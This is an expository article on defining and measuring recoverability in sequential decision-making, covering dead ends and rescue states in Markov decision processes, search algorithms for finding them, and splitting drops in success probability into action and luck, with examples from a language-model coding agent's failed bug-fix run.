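# Binary and graded definitions of recoverability in sequential decision-making

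## What makes a state recoverable

A situation part-way through a task is recoverable if the agent, having made some of its choices, can still succeed through the ones that remain. The agent might be a planning program, a robot, a doctor choosing treatments, or a language model running one computer command after another. Researchers use either a binary definition, which classifies each situation as lost or not lost, or a graded one, which assigns it the remaining chance of success. The two often agree, but when they don't, the choice of definition changes which step of a failed run is blamed for the failure and which actions a cautious agent should avoid.

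*Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures* (Shen, Tang and colleagues, 2026) analyzes a run in which it is hard to say when the agent lost. The agent was a small program wrapped around an open-weight language model, Qwen3.6-27B. It had 100 steps to fix a real bug in the spacing of subfigures in Matplotlib, a Python plotting library. At step 5 the agent read the code of the SubFigure class. At step 6 it ran a file search to look into a different class, GridSpec, writing that the spacing must be handled there, which was wrong. The search changed nothing, and the agent did not edit the repository until step 23. The first explicit sign of trouble after that edit came at step 31, and the run ended in failure at step 57.

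To find out how much step 6 had hurt the agent's chances of fixing the bug, Shen and colleagues rebuilt the state just before and just after that step and had the agent continue 32 times from each. It fixed the bug in 9 of the runs that started before step 6 and in none of the runs that started after it.

So had the agent lost at step 6, with 51 steps still to go? In one sense, almost certainly not. The repository was still unedited, and the study included only tasks that the same agent solves from scratch in two to six tries out of eight. A competent programmer taking over at that moment would have had every chance. In another sense it very nearly had: this agent, with this idea already in its history, failed every time. (Even 32 failures in a row do not prove that success was impossible. By the Wilson bound, the statistical limit that Shen and colleagues use, a true chance of up to about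 8% would fit.)

### States, actions and policies

The terms for defining recoverability precisely come from the Markov decision process (MDP), the standard mathematical model of decisions with uncertain outcomes. *A Theory of Goal-Oriented MDPs with Dead Ends* (Kolobov, Mausam and Weld, 2012) sets out these terms for tasks with a goal.

A state is everything about the situation that affects what can happen next. For a language-model agent, that includes the environment (files, web pages, accounts) and the agent's own recorded history, because the model reads the history before each choice. The Matplotlib run shows why the history must be included, since the agent's prospects changed at step 6 even though the repository stayed the same. The state can also include things that don't appear on the screen. *Lost in Recovery* (2026), a study of agents that operate a computer, gives the example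 of a hidden configuration file that has changed while the screenshot looks identical.

An action moves the agent from one state to another, and the outcome may be random, so each state and action has a probability for each possible next state. A run ends in success or failure when it reaches a terminal state. A policy is the rule by which an agent picks its actions. It may be random, and it usually is for language models because they sample their output, so the same history can produce different commands. That is how 32 continuations from the same state could end in 9 successes and 23 failures.

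Now fix a state s and a policy π. The chance of success from s under π is the sum, over all later steps t, of the probability that the run first reaches success at step t:

P^π(s) = Σₜ Pr(first success at step t, starting from s and following π)

Two policies matter for recoverability. One is the best there is, and it yields the best-case success probability:

P\*(s) = max over all π of P^π(s)

The other is the policy of the agent at hand. Its success probability is V(s), the chance of success from s if this particular agent carries on. (The letter needs watching. Shen and colleagues use V in this sense; elsewhere it often stands for an expected total of rewards, which need not be a probability at all.)

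V(s) can never exceed P\*(s), because P\*(s) is the maximum over all policies, including the agent's own. So if P\*(s) = 0, no agent can recover from s, while V(s) = 0 shows only that one particular agent cannot. P\* depends on the environment and its rules, whereas V also depends on the agent. In the Matplotlib run, the estimate of V fell from about 0.28 to zero at step 6, while P\*, which nobody measured, very probably hardly changed.

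Under the binary definition, a state is recoverable if P\*(s) > 0 and lost if P\*(s) = 0. Kolobov and colleagues call any lost state a dead end. Fatemi, Killian and colleagues (2021), in *Medical Dead-ends and Learning to Identify High-risk States and Treatments*, keep the name for lost states that are not yet terminal. Their usage is more helpful, since there is no question of recovery once a run has ended in failure. They studied patients with sepsis in intensive care, and they define a medical dead end as a condition from which the patient will die whatever the doctors do next, though death may be hours away and treatment continues. They also built a small grid game in which a player that has entered the dead-end region may go on choosing actions for a random number of moves before it reaches the losing exit.

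Fatemi and colleagues pair the dead end with its opposite, the rescue state, where P\*(s) = 1 and some sequence of choices is sure to succeed. No action can take an agent out of a dead end, but one bad choice may take it out of a rescue state, because success is guaranteed only if the agent keeps choosing correctly.

Planning theory long left out dead ends. Its standard model, the stochastic shortest path problem, assumes that some policy reaches the goal with certainty from every state, or in other words that every state is a rescue state. Kolobov and colleagues wanted a theory for tasks where that assumption fails, such as driving a rover on Mars or climbing Everest.

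### An example with five states

A small made-up task shows where the two definitions differ. The agent starts in state s0, where it has three actions. Careful leads to state R with probability 0.9 and to state D with probability 0.1. Fast leads to state H, and Reckless leads to state N. In R, the agent has a right action, which always ends the task in success, and a wrong action, which leads to D. In H and N, the agent has no choices. The task succeeds with probability 0.5 from H and 0.02 from N, and otherwise fails. In D, the agent can still act, but every path ends in failure.

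| State | What can happen next | P\* | Binary verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| s0 | Careful: R (0.9) or D (0.1). Fast: H. Reckless: N | 0.9 | not lost |
| R | Right action: success. Wrong action: D | 1 | not lost |
| H | Success (0.5) or failure (0.5) | 0.5 | not lost |
| N | Success (0.02) or failure (0.98) | 0.02 | not lost |
| D | Failure on every path | 0 | lost |

P\* for s0 is 0.9, the largest value among its three actions. Careful is worth 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0 = 0.9, Fast is worth 0.5 and Reckless is worth 0.02. For a task with thousands of states, this comparison needs an algorithm.

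The binary definition classes R, H and N all as recoverable, even though an agent in R can always avoid failure and an agent in N will fail 49 times out of 50. The graded definition gives R a value of 1, N a value of 0.02, and H a value in between.

The two definitions diverge further when the binary one becomes a rule for choosing actions, such as "never risk entering a lost state". From s0, only Careful can lead straight to D, so the rule forbids Careful, which is the best action. It permits Reckless, which goes to N and from there almost always to terminal failure without passing through a dead end. Counting every later way of failing as well repairs the rule, but the repaired rule compares probabilities and is no longer binary. The smallest probability of failing that any policy can achieve from s is 1 − P\*(s).

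The graded definition also has a weakness, because very small success probabilities are hard to measure. Suppose an observer does not know the rules of the task and can only watch agents try. From N, where each try succeeds with probability 0.02, 32 tries in a row all fail about 52% of the time (0.98 to the power 32). From D, every try fails. A measured success rate of zero therefore cannot distinguish N from D, but a proof from the rules that no path from D succeeds can. N is a near-dead end, a state whose success probability is very small but above zero. Calling such a state lost requires choosing a threshold.

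All the figures so far assume perfect play. An agent that finds the right action in R only 3 times out of 10 has V(R) = 0.3, while V(H) is still 0.5 because there is no decision to make in H. R is the best state in the task according to P\*, but for this agent it is worse than H. The agent's best first move is therefore Fast (0.5) rather than Careful (0.9 × 0.3 = 0.27), and advice based on P\* alone would be wrong for it.

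The middle values of P\*, 0.5 and 0.02, arise only because some actions have random outcomes. In *Teaching Agents in their Own Style*, Ishmam and Marino (2026) train agents to carry out tasks on websites and treat the browser as deterministic: the same click in the same state always has the same result. Perfect play from a given state then either always succeeds or never does, so P\* is always 0 or 1 and the binary definition loses nothing about the environment. Any grading has to come from V, which depends on the agent's own policy. Under this assumption, Ishmam and Marino prove that every failed run of a task that was solvable at the outset has exactly one first fatal step, and that the agent had a better action available at that step. When outcomes are random, the agent may have had no better action. For example, a run that goes from s0 through Fast to H and then fails became unrecoverable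 on its last move, yet no better action was available in H.

### What a definition has to state

The claim that a state is recoverable, or that the agent has a 30% chance of success from it, is clear only if we specify what counts as success, which actions the agent may take, which policy makes the later choices, and how many steps remain. In the example, success means the terminal success, the agent may take only the listed actions, P\* assumes the best policy, and the number of steps is unlimited. Published definitions differ on all four, often while using the same word.

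Studies differ in which target states count as success. *REVERSAL-BENCH* (2026), which concerns agents that learn without anyone resetting the environment between attempts, defines a state as recoverable if permitted actions can return the system to where attempts begin. *Lost in Recovery* instead uses a particular earlier state of the same run as the target. Both definitions differ from being able to finish the task. An agent whose task is to send an email succeeds by sending it, even though it cannot return to the state before the email was sent. The same mathematics applies in each case, with "success" standing for whatever set of target states the study uses, but a state that is recoverable under one definition may not be under another.

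The permitted actions matter as much. *Revisable by Design* (2026) divides an agent's state into its context, which an operator can always cut back to an earlier point, and the outside world, where some changes have no undo. If cutting back counts as a permitted action, then the agent in the Matplotlib run was not lost even by its own standard after step 6: one step back it had 9 chances in 32. If it must carry on with its history intact, the estimate is zero. Zhang and Liu (2026), in *Recoverability as a System Primitive for Long-Horizon AI Agents*, show how a rule can close a route that is physically open. When a tool call fails and may or may not have written something to an outside system, repeating it could duplicate the write, so a policy may forbid the retry even though the saved state is sound. (Their own use of "recoverability" is different again. For them it is an ability of the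 whole system, to pick a justified saved state and a permitted action, or else to stop.)

P\* and V each specify whose policy recoverability depends on, but a looser definition is also in use. In *Failure as a Process*, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026) had people mark the step at which each of 1,184 failed runs of command-line coding agents became unrecoverable. In one run, the agent tried to change into the project's folder at step 2, but the command failed without a message and the agent began to build a website in the wrong place. The annotators marked the run as unrecoverable at step 6, and the first error message came at step 23. A better agent could presumably have changed folder at step 7 and moved its files across, so P\* probably had not reached zero at step 6. V may not have either, since the same agent might have noticed the mistake on another try. Zhao and colleagues use "unrecoverable"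 to mean that they saw no recovery, and they do not claim that recovery was impossible.

Recoverability also depends on how many steps are left. Every successful path from s0 takes two moves, so an agent in s0 with one move left has a best-case chance of success of 0, compared with 0.9 if there were no limit. When there is a limit, the steps remaining are part of the state. In *DetourBench* (2026), an agent opens records and takes workflow actions, with a budget of one and a half times the fewest such accesses that could succeed, as found by computer search. Of 99 failed runs, 95 used up the budget, and the median distance from success at the end was three accesses. Only a wrong final commitment makes success impossible under the task rules, so by those rules alone the 95 runs were recoverable until they ended, but with the budget included they became unrecoverable earlier.

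Ishmam and Marino, who do count the remaining budget, ran into the same ambiguity when they compared a language model's guesses at the fatal step in 200 failed web runs with human annotation. If a run is lost when too few steps remain to finish the task, none of the model's guesses were too late. If a run is lost when the agent enters a loop that it never leaves, about 10% were too late. The first definition is about P\*, while the second is about the agent's behavior, since the agent could have finished the task if it had left the loop.

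## How to find states from which success is impossible

The target, the permitted actions and the number of steps together determine which states are lost. If a task has finitely many states and known rules, a computer can identify the lost states exactly. Kolobov and colleagues define dead ends through MAXPROB, the problem of finding P\* for every state, ignoring action costs. P\* is 0 at dead ends and 1 at rescue states.

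Write T(s, a, s′) for the probability that action a in state s leads to state s′. P\* equals 1 at every goal state, and at every other state it satisfies

P\*(s) = maxₐ Σₛ′ T(s, a, s′) P\*(s′)

Solving this equation is an unreliable way to find dead ends because it can have several solutions. Suppose that D, the lost state in the five-state example, also had a Wait action that leads back to D. The equation for D becomes x = max(x, 0), which every number from 0 to 1 solves. A program that starts with a guess of 1 for every non-terminal state and keeps updating would leave D at 1, as if success were certain there, and would also rate s0 at 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 1 = 1. Kolobov and colleagues add a step that looks for such loops among the actions that currently seem best, lowers the values and resumes updating. The true P\* is always the smallest solution, as Forejt, Kwiatkowska and colleagues (2011)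 note in a tutorial on checking probabilistic systems. The states where P\* is 0 can also be found without solving any equation.

### Searching backwards from the goal

The method that Forejt and colleagues give for this has three steps:

1. Put the goal states in a set L.
2. Add to L every state that has at least one action with a positive chance of leading into L.
3. Repeat step 2 until it adds nothing. The states outside L are exactly those with P\* = 0.

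In the five-state example, L starts with only the success state. The first round adds R (through its right action), H and N, since each can reach success in one step. The second round adds s0. The third adds nothing, because D leads only to failure. D and the failure state remain outside L, so D is the only dead end.

The method works because every state in L has a chain of possible moves to the goal. An agent that chooses the actions along this chain succeeds with probability at least the product of the moves' probabilities, which is more than zero. No such chain starts from a state outside L, so no policy can succeed from there. Each round except the last adds at least one state, so the search always ends.

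The result is also easy to check. Chatterjee, Quatmann and colleagues (2025), in *Fixed Point Certificates for Reachability and Expected Rewards in MDPs*, label each state with its distance from the goal in moves. In the example, the labels are 0 for success, 1 for R, H and N, 2 for s0, and infinity for D and failure. To confirm the infinite labels, a checker verifies that no state labeled infinity is a goal or has an action that can lead to a state with a finite label. It can check one state at a time, without trusting the program that ran the search. Chatterjee and colleagues wanted such certificates because the programs that analyze these models can contain bugs and rounding errors.

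### Finding the rescue states

Rescue states need a more careful search. It would be wrong to look for states that can never reach failure, since R can reach failure through its wrong action and is still a rescue state. What matters is whether the agent can choose its way around every danger. Forejt and colleagues nest one search inside another:

1. Start with a candidate set C that contains all states.
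2. Search backwards from the goal as before, but add a state to L only if one of its actions has all its possible outcomes in C and at least one of them in L.
3. Replace C with the resulting L and repeat step 2 until C stops shrinking. The states left in C are those with P\* = 1.

On the first pass through the example, C contains every state, so the extra condition excludes nothing and the search again finds success, R, H, N and s0. On the second pass, H and N drop out because each may lead to failure, which is no longer in C. The state s0 also drops out because none of its actions qualifies. Careful may lead to D, which is no longer in C either. Fast leads only to H, which is still in C but never enters L on this pass, and Reckless fails the same way through N. Only success and R remain, and a third pass changes nothing, so R is the only rescue state.

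Doyen and van den Bogaard (2022), in *Bounds for Synchronizing Markov Decision Processes*, explain why this works. From any state in the final set, the agent can reach the goal with positive probability while being certain to stay inside the set. If an attempt fails, the agent is still in the set, so it can keep trying until it succeeds.

Success is certain here only in the sense that it has probability 1. In a model that Forejt and colleagues use, an action called *safe* succeeds with probability 0.3 and otherwise returns the agent to an earlier state, where it can try again. P\* is 1, although a run that never succeeds is possible. With a limit of ten tries, the chance of success would be 1 − 0.7¹⁰, or about 0.97, so the state would no longer be a rescue state. Forejt and colleagues also analyze a version in which *safe* fails permanently with probability 0.1 and returns the agent with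 probability 0.6, which lowers P\* to 0.75.

### Why only the possible transitions matter

Both searches depend only on which probabilities are zero. Le Roux and Pérez (2017) state the general result in *The Complexity of Graph-Based Reductions for Reachability in Markov Decision Processes*. P\*(s) = 0 exactly when no path of positive-probability transitions leads from s to the goal. Suppose Careful led to R only 1% of the time instead of 90%, and N succeeded once in a million tries instead of once in fifty. P\*(s0) would fall from 0.9 to 0.5, since Fast would now be the best action, but D would still be the only dead end and R the only rescue state.

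Someone who knows the rules of a task can tell whether the best achievable chance of success from a state is 0, 1 or somewhere in between without estimating any probabilities. Comparing the states in between is harder. Le Roux and Pérez prove that deciding whether one state is at least as good as another for every choice of positive probabilities is coNP-complete in general, so no fast method is known and probably none exists.

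The drawback appears when the model is learned from data. Suppose a learned model of the example gives D a 0.001 probability of moving to success, when the true probability is 0. The graded values barely change, with P\*(D) rising from 0 to 0.001 and P\*(s0) from 0.9 to 0.9001. But the backward search now adds D to L in its first round, so the task appears to have no dead ends.

Some ways of fitting a model produce this error everywhere. A common precaution is to give a small positive probability to every transition that never occurred in the data. *The Smoothed Complexity of Policy Iteration for Markov Decision Processes* (2022) notes that if every transition becomes possible, every policy reaches the target with probability 1, even from states that were dead ends, so the model no longer represents the original problem.

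Missing transitions also cause errors. A model that lacks some transitions may label a live state dead, because removing a transition can cut a state off from the goal. It never labels a dead end live, because removing a transition never adds a path, as *The Complexity of Reachability in Parametric Markov Decision Processes* (2020) points out. Errors about rescue states can go either way. If the model lacks the 10% chance that Careful leads to D, s0 looks like a rescue state, and if it lacks the right action in R, R no longer looks like one. The size of the missing probability doesn't matter here, because any non-zero probability can break a guarantee of probability 1, as *Compositional Verification of Almost-Sure Büchi Objectives in MDPs* (2025) observes.

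If a transition has probability at least p whenever it exists, the chance of missing it in y tries of the action is at most (1 − p)^y. *Reinforcement Learning for Reachability* (2026) gives the resulting bound: concluding that an unseen transition is absent, with at most a δ chance of having missed it, takes y ≥ ln δ / ln(1 − p) tries. With δ = 0.05, that means 29 tries if p is 0.1 and 2,995 if p is 0.001. Each action in each state needs this many tries.

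The calculation depends on knowing p. *Certifying Almost-Sure Reachability in Unknown MDPs* (2026) gives an impossibility result for tasks with unknown rules, and attributes it entirely to transitions whose probability may be arbitrarily close to zero. The paper also shows that a program can learn a certificate from data if a lower bound on the non-zero probabilities is known. It calls this assumption mild, which is true for a board game or a well-understood machine, but it is hard to see where the bound would come from for an agent working on live websites. There, a claim that P\*(s) = 0 needs support from the rules of the environment.

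### Lost for every agent or for one

The discussion above concerns P\*. *Stochastic Shortest Path Problem with Failure Probability* (Otsubo, 2024) calls a state where V(s) = 0 a dead end for the policy in question. It also defines attention states, from which at least one policy has zero chance of success.

The backward search finds the dead ends for one policy if every action that the policy never takes is deleted first. R is a dead end for an agent that always picks the wrong action there, but not for one that picks the right action 3 times out of 10.

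To find the attention states, we look for the policy with the lowest chance of success instead of the highest. Otsubo calls this problem MINPROB, the opposite of MAXPROB. The search is the same, except that a state now enters L only if *every* action, rather than at least one, has a positive chance of leading into L. In the example, H and N enter in the first round because the agent has no choice there. R stays out because its wrong action has no chance of leading into L, and s0 stays out because Careful leads only to R and D. The attention states are therefore s0, R and D, but not N, because no choice the agent makes can reduce N's chance of success to zero.

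The three sets have different uses. If a state is a dead end for every policy, stopping the run is justified no matter who is in control, and a planner can permanently discard the state. If it is a dead end for only one policy, replacing the agent or going back to an earlier point is justified, since another agent might still succeed. In attention states that are not dead ends, the agent's own choices could make success impossible, so these states are good places for a human check.

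A language model ordinarily gives every possible next token some probability, so an agent that samples from it without a cutoff could in principle produce any command. Its chance of success is then above zero wherever some sequence of commands leads to success. Under the definition relative to one policy, V(s) = 0 therefore holds only where P\*(s) = 0 too. If the sampling settings discard unlikely tokens, V(s) can be exactly zero in a state that is not lost, but whether it is zero then depends on those settings. The Matplotlib agent's V after step 6 was therefore probably very small rather than zero.

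A fixed policy can also be fragile even if it always succeeds when undisturbed. *Resilient Strategies for Stochastic Systems* (Grover, Zubia and colleagues, 2026) defines a policy's breaking point as the smallest number of its decisions that an outside disturbance must override before the policy no longer meets its target. In the paper's example, a drone can reach its destination by flying close to some trees or by keeping its distance from them. Both routes succeed without wind, but a single gust can make the first fail. In the five-state example, a policy that starts in R and always takes the right action has a breaking point of 1, since one override sends it to D.

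### Large state spaces

The backward search as described needs a list of all states, which is too long to write down for many tasks. A task described by 100 yes-or-no facts can have up to 2¹⁰⁰ states, about 10³⁰. One way to avoid the list is to work on whole sets of states at once. *Leveraging the Power of Graph Algorithms* (2022) treats the search as a repeated operation that takes a set of states and returns all their predecessors. PRISM, a program for analyzing probabilistic models, stores such sets in binary decision diagrams, a data structure that can represent very large sets compactly if they have a regular pattern. PRISM runs the two searches, which it calls Prob0A and Prob1E, before it calculates any other probability.

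Planning programs that know their starting state often avoid visiting most other states by exploring forwards from the start and following the actions that currently look best. Kolobov and colleagues used a method called SixthSense to recognize dead ends during this search. It identifies many dead ends, though not necessarily all, and does not label live states as dead ends. The planner can then assign a value of 0 to each recognized dead end and 1 to every other state. These values may be too high but never too low, so the planner does not discard a state that could have led to success.

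Planners can spend many updates on a dead end they fail to detect. Kolobov and colleagues had planners minimize expected cost, with a fixed penalty for dead ends. Suppose every action in a dead end costs 1 and leads back to the same state. If the state's estimated cost starts at 0, each update raises it by only 1, so it takes 500 updates to reach a penalty of 500. Without a cap on the cost, some planners would never stop.

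On 21 benchmark problems, raising the penalty from 500 to 500 million increased solution time by a factor of at most 1.5, because SixthSense and a second estimation method caught most dead ends immediately. When Kolobov and colleagues switched both methods off, solution times rose by orders of magnitude.

Confirming that a task has no dead ends can also take a lot of computation. The initial guess of P\* = 1 everywhere is already correct for such a task, but the planner for MAXPROB still has to build a graph of every state reachable from the start, with every action, to verify it. In the benchmarks, planning that first maximized the chance of success took at least ten times as long as planning with a finite penalty, and the gap was widest on problems where success from the start was certain. Standard shortest-path planners are faster on tasks without dead ends because they assume there are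 none.

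## How to measure the chance that remains and the chance an action lost

The two searches pick out the states where the best-case chance is exactly 0 or exactly 1. Grading the states in between takes the transition probabilities themselves, and a decision about whose later choices count. The equation for P\* takes the maximum over the available actions, which amounts to assuming perfect play from here on. For a particular agent, the agent's own mix of actions replaces the maximum. If π(a|s) is the probability that the agent picks action a in state s, then at every non-terminal state

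V(s) = Σₐ π(a|s) Σₛ′ T(s, a, s′) V(s′)

with V equal to 1 at success and 0 at failure. Both are Bellman equations, which express the value of a state through the values of the states that can follow it. As with P\*, loops can give the equation for V several solutions, and the smallest is the right one.

The inner sum, written Q(s, a), is the chance of success if the agent takes action a now and then acts as usual. Q\*(s, a) is the chance if it takes a now and then acts optimally. V(s) is the average of Q(s, a) over the agent's choices, weighted by how likely it is to make each one, and P\*(s) is the largest Q\*(s, a) over all actions.

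### Both values on the example

Suppose an agent in the five-state example picks Careful 60% of the time, Fast 30% and Reckless 10%. In R it finds the right action only 10% of the time, so V(R) = 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 0 = 0.1. H and N offer no choices and keep their values of 0.5 and 0.02. For this agent, then, Careful is worth 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09, Fast 0.5 and Reckless 0.02, and

V(s0) = 0.6 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 0.02 = 0.206

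| State | P\* | V for this agent |
|---|---|---|
| s0 | 0.9 | 0.206 |
| R | 1 | 0.1 |
| H | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| N | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| D | 0 | 0 |

For the earlier agent that got R right 3 times out of 10, H is better than R and Fast is the best first move. H is better than R when the agent finds the right action in R less than half the time, but Fast is already the best first move when that rate is below 0.5 / 0.9, or about 56%, because Careful also risks D. An agent that gets R right 52% of the time is therefore better off in R than in H, but should still choose Fast.

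### Where intermediate values come from

In a deterministic environment, such as the browser in Ishmam and Marino's work, P\* is 1 if some sequence of actions reaches success and 0 if none does. Choosing at random between sequences cannot do better than choosing the best one. A reported best-case chance of 0.6 for a deterministic task must therefore be a degree of belief that P\* is 1.

In a deterministic environment, V can be any value from 0 to 1, because the agent may act at random. It equals the total probability of the successful sequences the agent might produce. If a task needs ten correct steps in a row, with no way back from a mistake, and the agent gets each step right 95% of the time, V at the start is 0.95¹⁰, or about 0.6, while P\* is 1. If the agent always takes the same action in the same state, V is 0 or 1, like P\*.

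P\* can equal 1 in a situation that hardly anyone would call recoverable. Suppose an agent has to log in to an account and has no way to find the password. Some string opens the account, so a policy that types this string exists, and P\* is 1. P\* is the maximum over all policies, including ones that happen to contain information the agent could never obtain. Researchers can rule these out by allowing only policies that act on what the agent has observed, but they then need a probability for each possible password, and the best-case chance becomes a graded quantity again.

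### Splitting a loss into action and luck

The value drop of a step is the chance of success before it minus the chance after it. Adding and subtracting Q(s, a) splits it in two:

V(s) − V(s′) = [V(s) − Q(s, a)] + [Q(s, a) − V(s′)]

The action part, V(s) − Q(s, a), is what the agent lost by choosing a. The luck part, Q(s, a) − V(s′), is how far the value of the state it reached falls below the average value after a. The same split works with P\* and Q\* in place of V and Q.

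Pan and Schölkopf (2024), in *Skill or Luck?*, derive this split for any total of rewards, of which the chance of success is the special case with a reward of 1 for succeeding and nothing else. They begin with two people who buy lottery tickets, one of whom wins. Both choices of numbers had the same expected prize, so the winner's choice explains none of the difference. To turn this into mathematics they treat the environment as a second player, nature, which moves after the agent and picks the next state according to the transition probabilities. The luck part is then the effect of nature's move, just as the action part is the effect of the agent's. (Their signs run the other way, since they count gains. Their advantage of an action, Q(s, a) − V(s), is the action part with its sign reversed.)

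In the example, suppose the agent plays Careful and lands in D. Its best-case chance, P\*, falls from 0.9 to 0. Careful was the best action, with Q\* = 0.9, so the action part is 0 and the whole loss of 0.9 is luck. Now suppose it plays Reckless and lands in N. P\* falls from 0.9 to 0.02, and since Reckless always leads to N, the whole loss of 0.88 is due to the action. The two drops are almost the same size, but only the agent that chose Reckless made a mistake, and its move was about the worst available.

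*Counterfactual Shapley Credit Assignment* (2026) includes a test task that isolates the same distinction. The agent takes 100 steps, and its first action selects one of two branches. On the skill branch, its final action decides whether it receives the reward. On the luck branch, a fair coin decides at step 2, whatever the agent does. After discounting for delay, the skill branch with the right final action is worth exactly twice as much as the luck branch, or 1 against 0.5 on a common scale. By the best-case measure, choosing the luck branch loses 0.5, the coin then moves the value to 0 or 1, and no later action loses anything. A method that assigns credit from the result alone would also credit or blame those later actions. With 100 steps, learning methods that could not credit an early choice for a late reward settled on the luck branch.

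Measuring V before and after a step gives the drop, but splitting the drop between the action and luck also requires Q(s, a). Q(s, a) is an average over everything the action might have led to, so the observer must know the transition probabilities or repeat the action from the same state. In a deterministic environment, the action has only one possible result, so Q(s, a) equals V(s′) and the luck part is zero. A file search in an unchanged repository is deterministic, so in the Matplotlib run the fall from about 0.28 to zero at step 6 is due entirely to the agent's action. The action here has to include the sentence about GridSpec that the model wrote beside the command, because that sentence entered the history too.

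### Drops along a run

Write s₀, s₁, …, sₙ for the states of a run from the start to its end. The drops add up to

[V(s₀) − V(s₁)] + [V(s₁) − V(s₂)] + … + [V(sₙ₋₁) − V(sₙ)] = V(s₀) − V(sₙ)

because every intermediate value appears once with a plus and once with a minus. The last value is 1 or 0, so the drops of a run add up to its starting value minus its outcome. The table does the accounting with P\* for five runs of the example, each of which starts at 0.9.

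| Run | Lost through actions | Lost through luck | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Careful, D, failure | 0 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Reckless, N, failure | 0.88 | 0.02 | 0.9 |
| Careful, R, wrong action, D, failure | 1 | −0.1 | 0.9 |
| Fast, H, success | 0.4 | −0.5 | −0.1 |
| Careful, R, right action, success | 0 | −0.1 | −0.1 |

A negative drop is a recovery, meaning that the chance of success went up. This happens in the run through Fast and H, where choosing Fast lowered the chance by 0.4 and a good outcome at H then raised it by 0.5. The agent made a poor choice and still succeeded, so this run would look the same as the faultless one in the last row if only outcomes were recorded.

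The graded definition also shows that the run through Reckless went wrong mainly at its first step, which lost 0.88 of the initial 0.9 chance. Under the binary definition, the run was not lost until its last move, because N still offers a chance of 0.02.

Every failed run from the same start loses the same total chance of success. A finding that failed runs lose 0.9 on average therefore only restates the starting value and doesn't measure how well the agent played. The useful information is how the total divides among the steps, and between the agent's actions and luck.

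### Measuring against perfect play or against the agent's own average

With P\*, the action part of a drop can never be negative, because P\*(s) is the largest Q\*(s, a). The chance can still rise, but only through luck. With V, actions are compared with the agent's own average, so an action that is better than average counts as a gain. For the agent above, Fast gains 0.5 − 0.206 = 0.294, while Careful loses 0.116 and Reckless loses 0.186. Weighted by how often the agent picks each action, these gains and losses cancel exactly, as Pan and Schölkopf note they must for any policy measured against itself.

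The choice between P\* and V matters most for habitual mistakes. When this agent picks the wrong action in R, the loss measured with P\* is 1, because the right action would have guaranteed success. Measured with V, the loss is only 0.1, because V(R) already accounts for the agent making this mistake nine times out of ten. If an agent always picks the wrong action in R, V(R) is 0, and the loss measured with V is also 0 even though that action makes failure certain. V is therefore poor at finding errors an agent makes every time, but good at finding steps where the agent did worse than it usually does.

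Similarly, in the two-branch task, both branches are worth 0.5 to an agent that picks the final action on the skill branch by tossing a coin, so neither choice of branch lowers its own V.

Another property of V helps in checking published measurements. The Bellman equation for V states that the value after a step, averaged over the agent's choices and over chance, equals the value before it. The average drop at each step must therefore be zero over a large, unselected set of the agent's own runs. If the measured chance of success declines on average across all runs, successes included, then either the estimates are biased or the continuations differ in some way from the original runs. A decline should appear when only failed runs are studied, because choosing those runs selects for it.

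A 2002 lemma by Kakade and Langford links the two yardsticks, and Pan and Schölkopf rederive it by averaging their decomposition over the runs of a different policy. That second policy's chance of success equals the agent's own chance plus the expected total of the gains from the second policy's actions, measured with the agent's V and Q. In the example, suppose the second policy plays perfectly. It chooses Careful, for a gain of −0.116. With probability 0.9 it then reaches R and picks the right action, for a gain of 1 − 0.1 = 0.9. The expected total is −0.116 + 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.694, and adding the agent's own 0.206 gives the best-case chance of 0.9.

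The negative first term means that, judged by its own V, this agent should play Careful less often. That is sound advice as long as the agent cannot handle R, but it reverses if the agent learns the right action there. A list of an agent's worst steps by V is therefore valid only for the current agent and has to be redone after each change.

Applying the lemma in the other direction, with perfect play as the reference, divides the gap between P\*(s0) and V(s0) among the agent's mistakes. The wrong action in R accounts for 0.6 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 1 = 0.486 of the gap, the choice of Fast for 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.12 and the choice of Reckless for 0.1 × 0.88 = 0.088, which again add up to 0.694. This is probably the most useful breakdown for someone who wants to improve the agent, but it requires P\*, which is hard to obtain outside small models.

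### When attempts cost something

If actions have no cost, a chance of 0.02 is better than none. If they do, someone has to decide how much a small chance is worth. Kolobov and colleagues give two ways to decide, and illustrate the first with a fan who remembers only on the day that they have a ticket to a concert in another city. A private jet would almost certainly arrive in time, and a regular airline with a connection might not. Missing the concert costs no more than the price of the ticket, so the airline is the sensible choice even though it is more likely to arrive late.

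Their finite-penalty criterion puts a price K on ending in a dead end and minimizes the expected total cost J, where C(s, a) is the cost of taking action a in state s:

J(s) = min { K, minₐ [ C(s, a) + Σₛ′ T(s, a, s′) J(s′) ] }

The K inside the outer minimum lets the agent give up in any state and take the penalty K. Suppose the attempt from N costs 5. Trying then costs 5 + 0.98K on average and giving up costs K, so the attempt is worth making only if 0.02K > 5, or K > 250. With K = 100, the agent gives up. In general, an attempt that costs c and succeeds with probability p is worth making when p > c/K. Without the option to give up, N would cost 5 + 98 = 103 on average when K is 100, more than the 100 for a dead end, even though success is still possible from N. Kolobov and colleagues added the option to remove this anomaly.

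The penalty K also determines how much risk the agent takes. In one of their examples, the agent can choose an action that costs 1 and succeeds half the time, otherwise ending in a dead end, or an action that costs 3 and always succeeds. The risky action has an expected cost of 1 + 0.5K, and giving up at once costs K. Giving up has the lowest expected cost when K is below 2, the risky action when K is between 2 and 4, and the sure action when K is above 4. At exactly 4 the two actions tie, so a planner might return either one, although the sure action succeeds twice as often, because the criterion counts the chance of success only through its effect on expected cost.

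For some undertakings, no finite penalty for failure is acceptable. Kolobov and colleagues give the example of climbing Everest, where a dead end means a climber's death. If the penalty is infinite and no policy avoids all risk, every policy has an infinite expected cost, so expected cost can't be used to rank them. Their infinite-penalty criterion therefore ranks policies by their chance of success and breaks ties by cost, counting only successful runs. Under this criterion, the attempt from N is always worth making, whatever it costs, because a 0.02 chance of success is better than none.

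Kolobov and colleagues prove that the two criteria select exactly the same policies when the penalty K is above some finite value. They know of no principled way to compute that value in advance, but they say it is usually easy to guess, and 500 was enough on all their benchmark problems.

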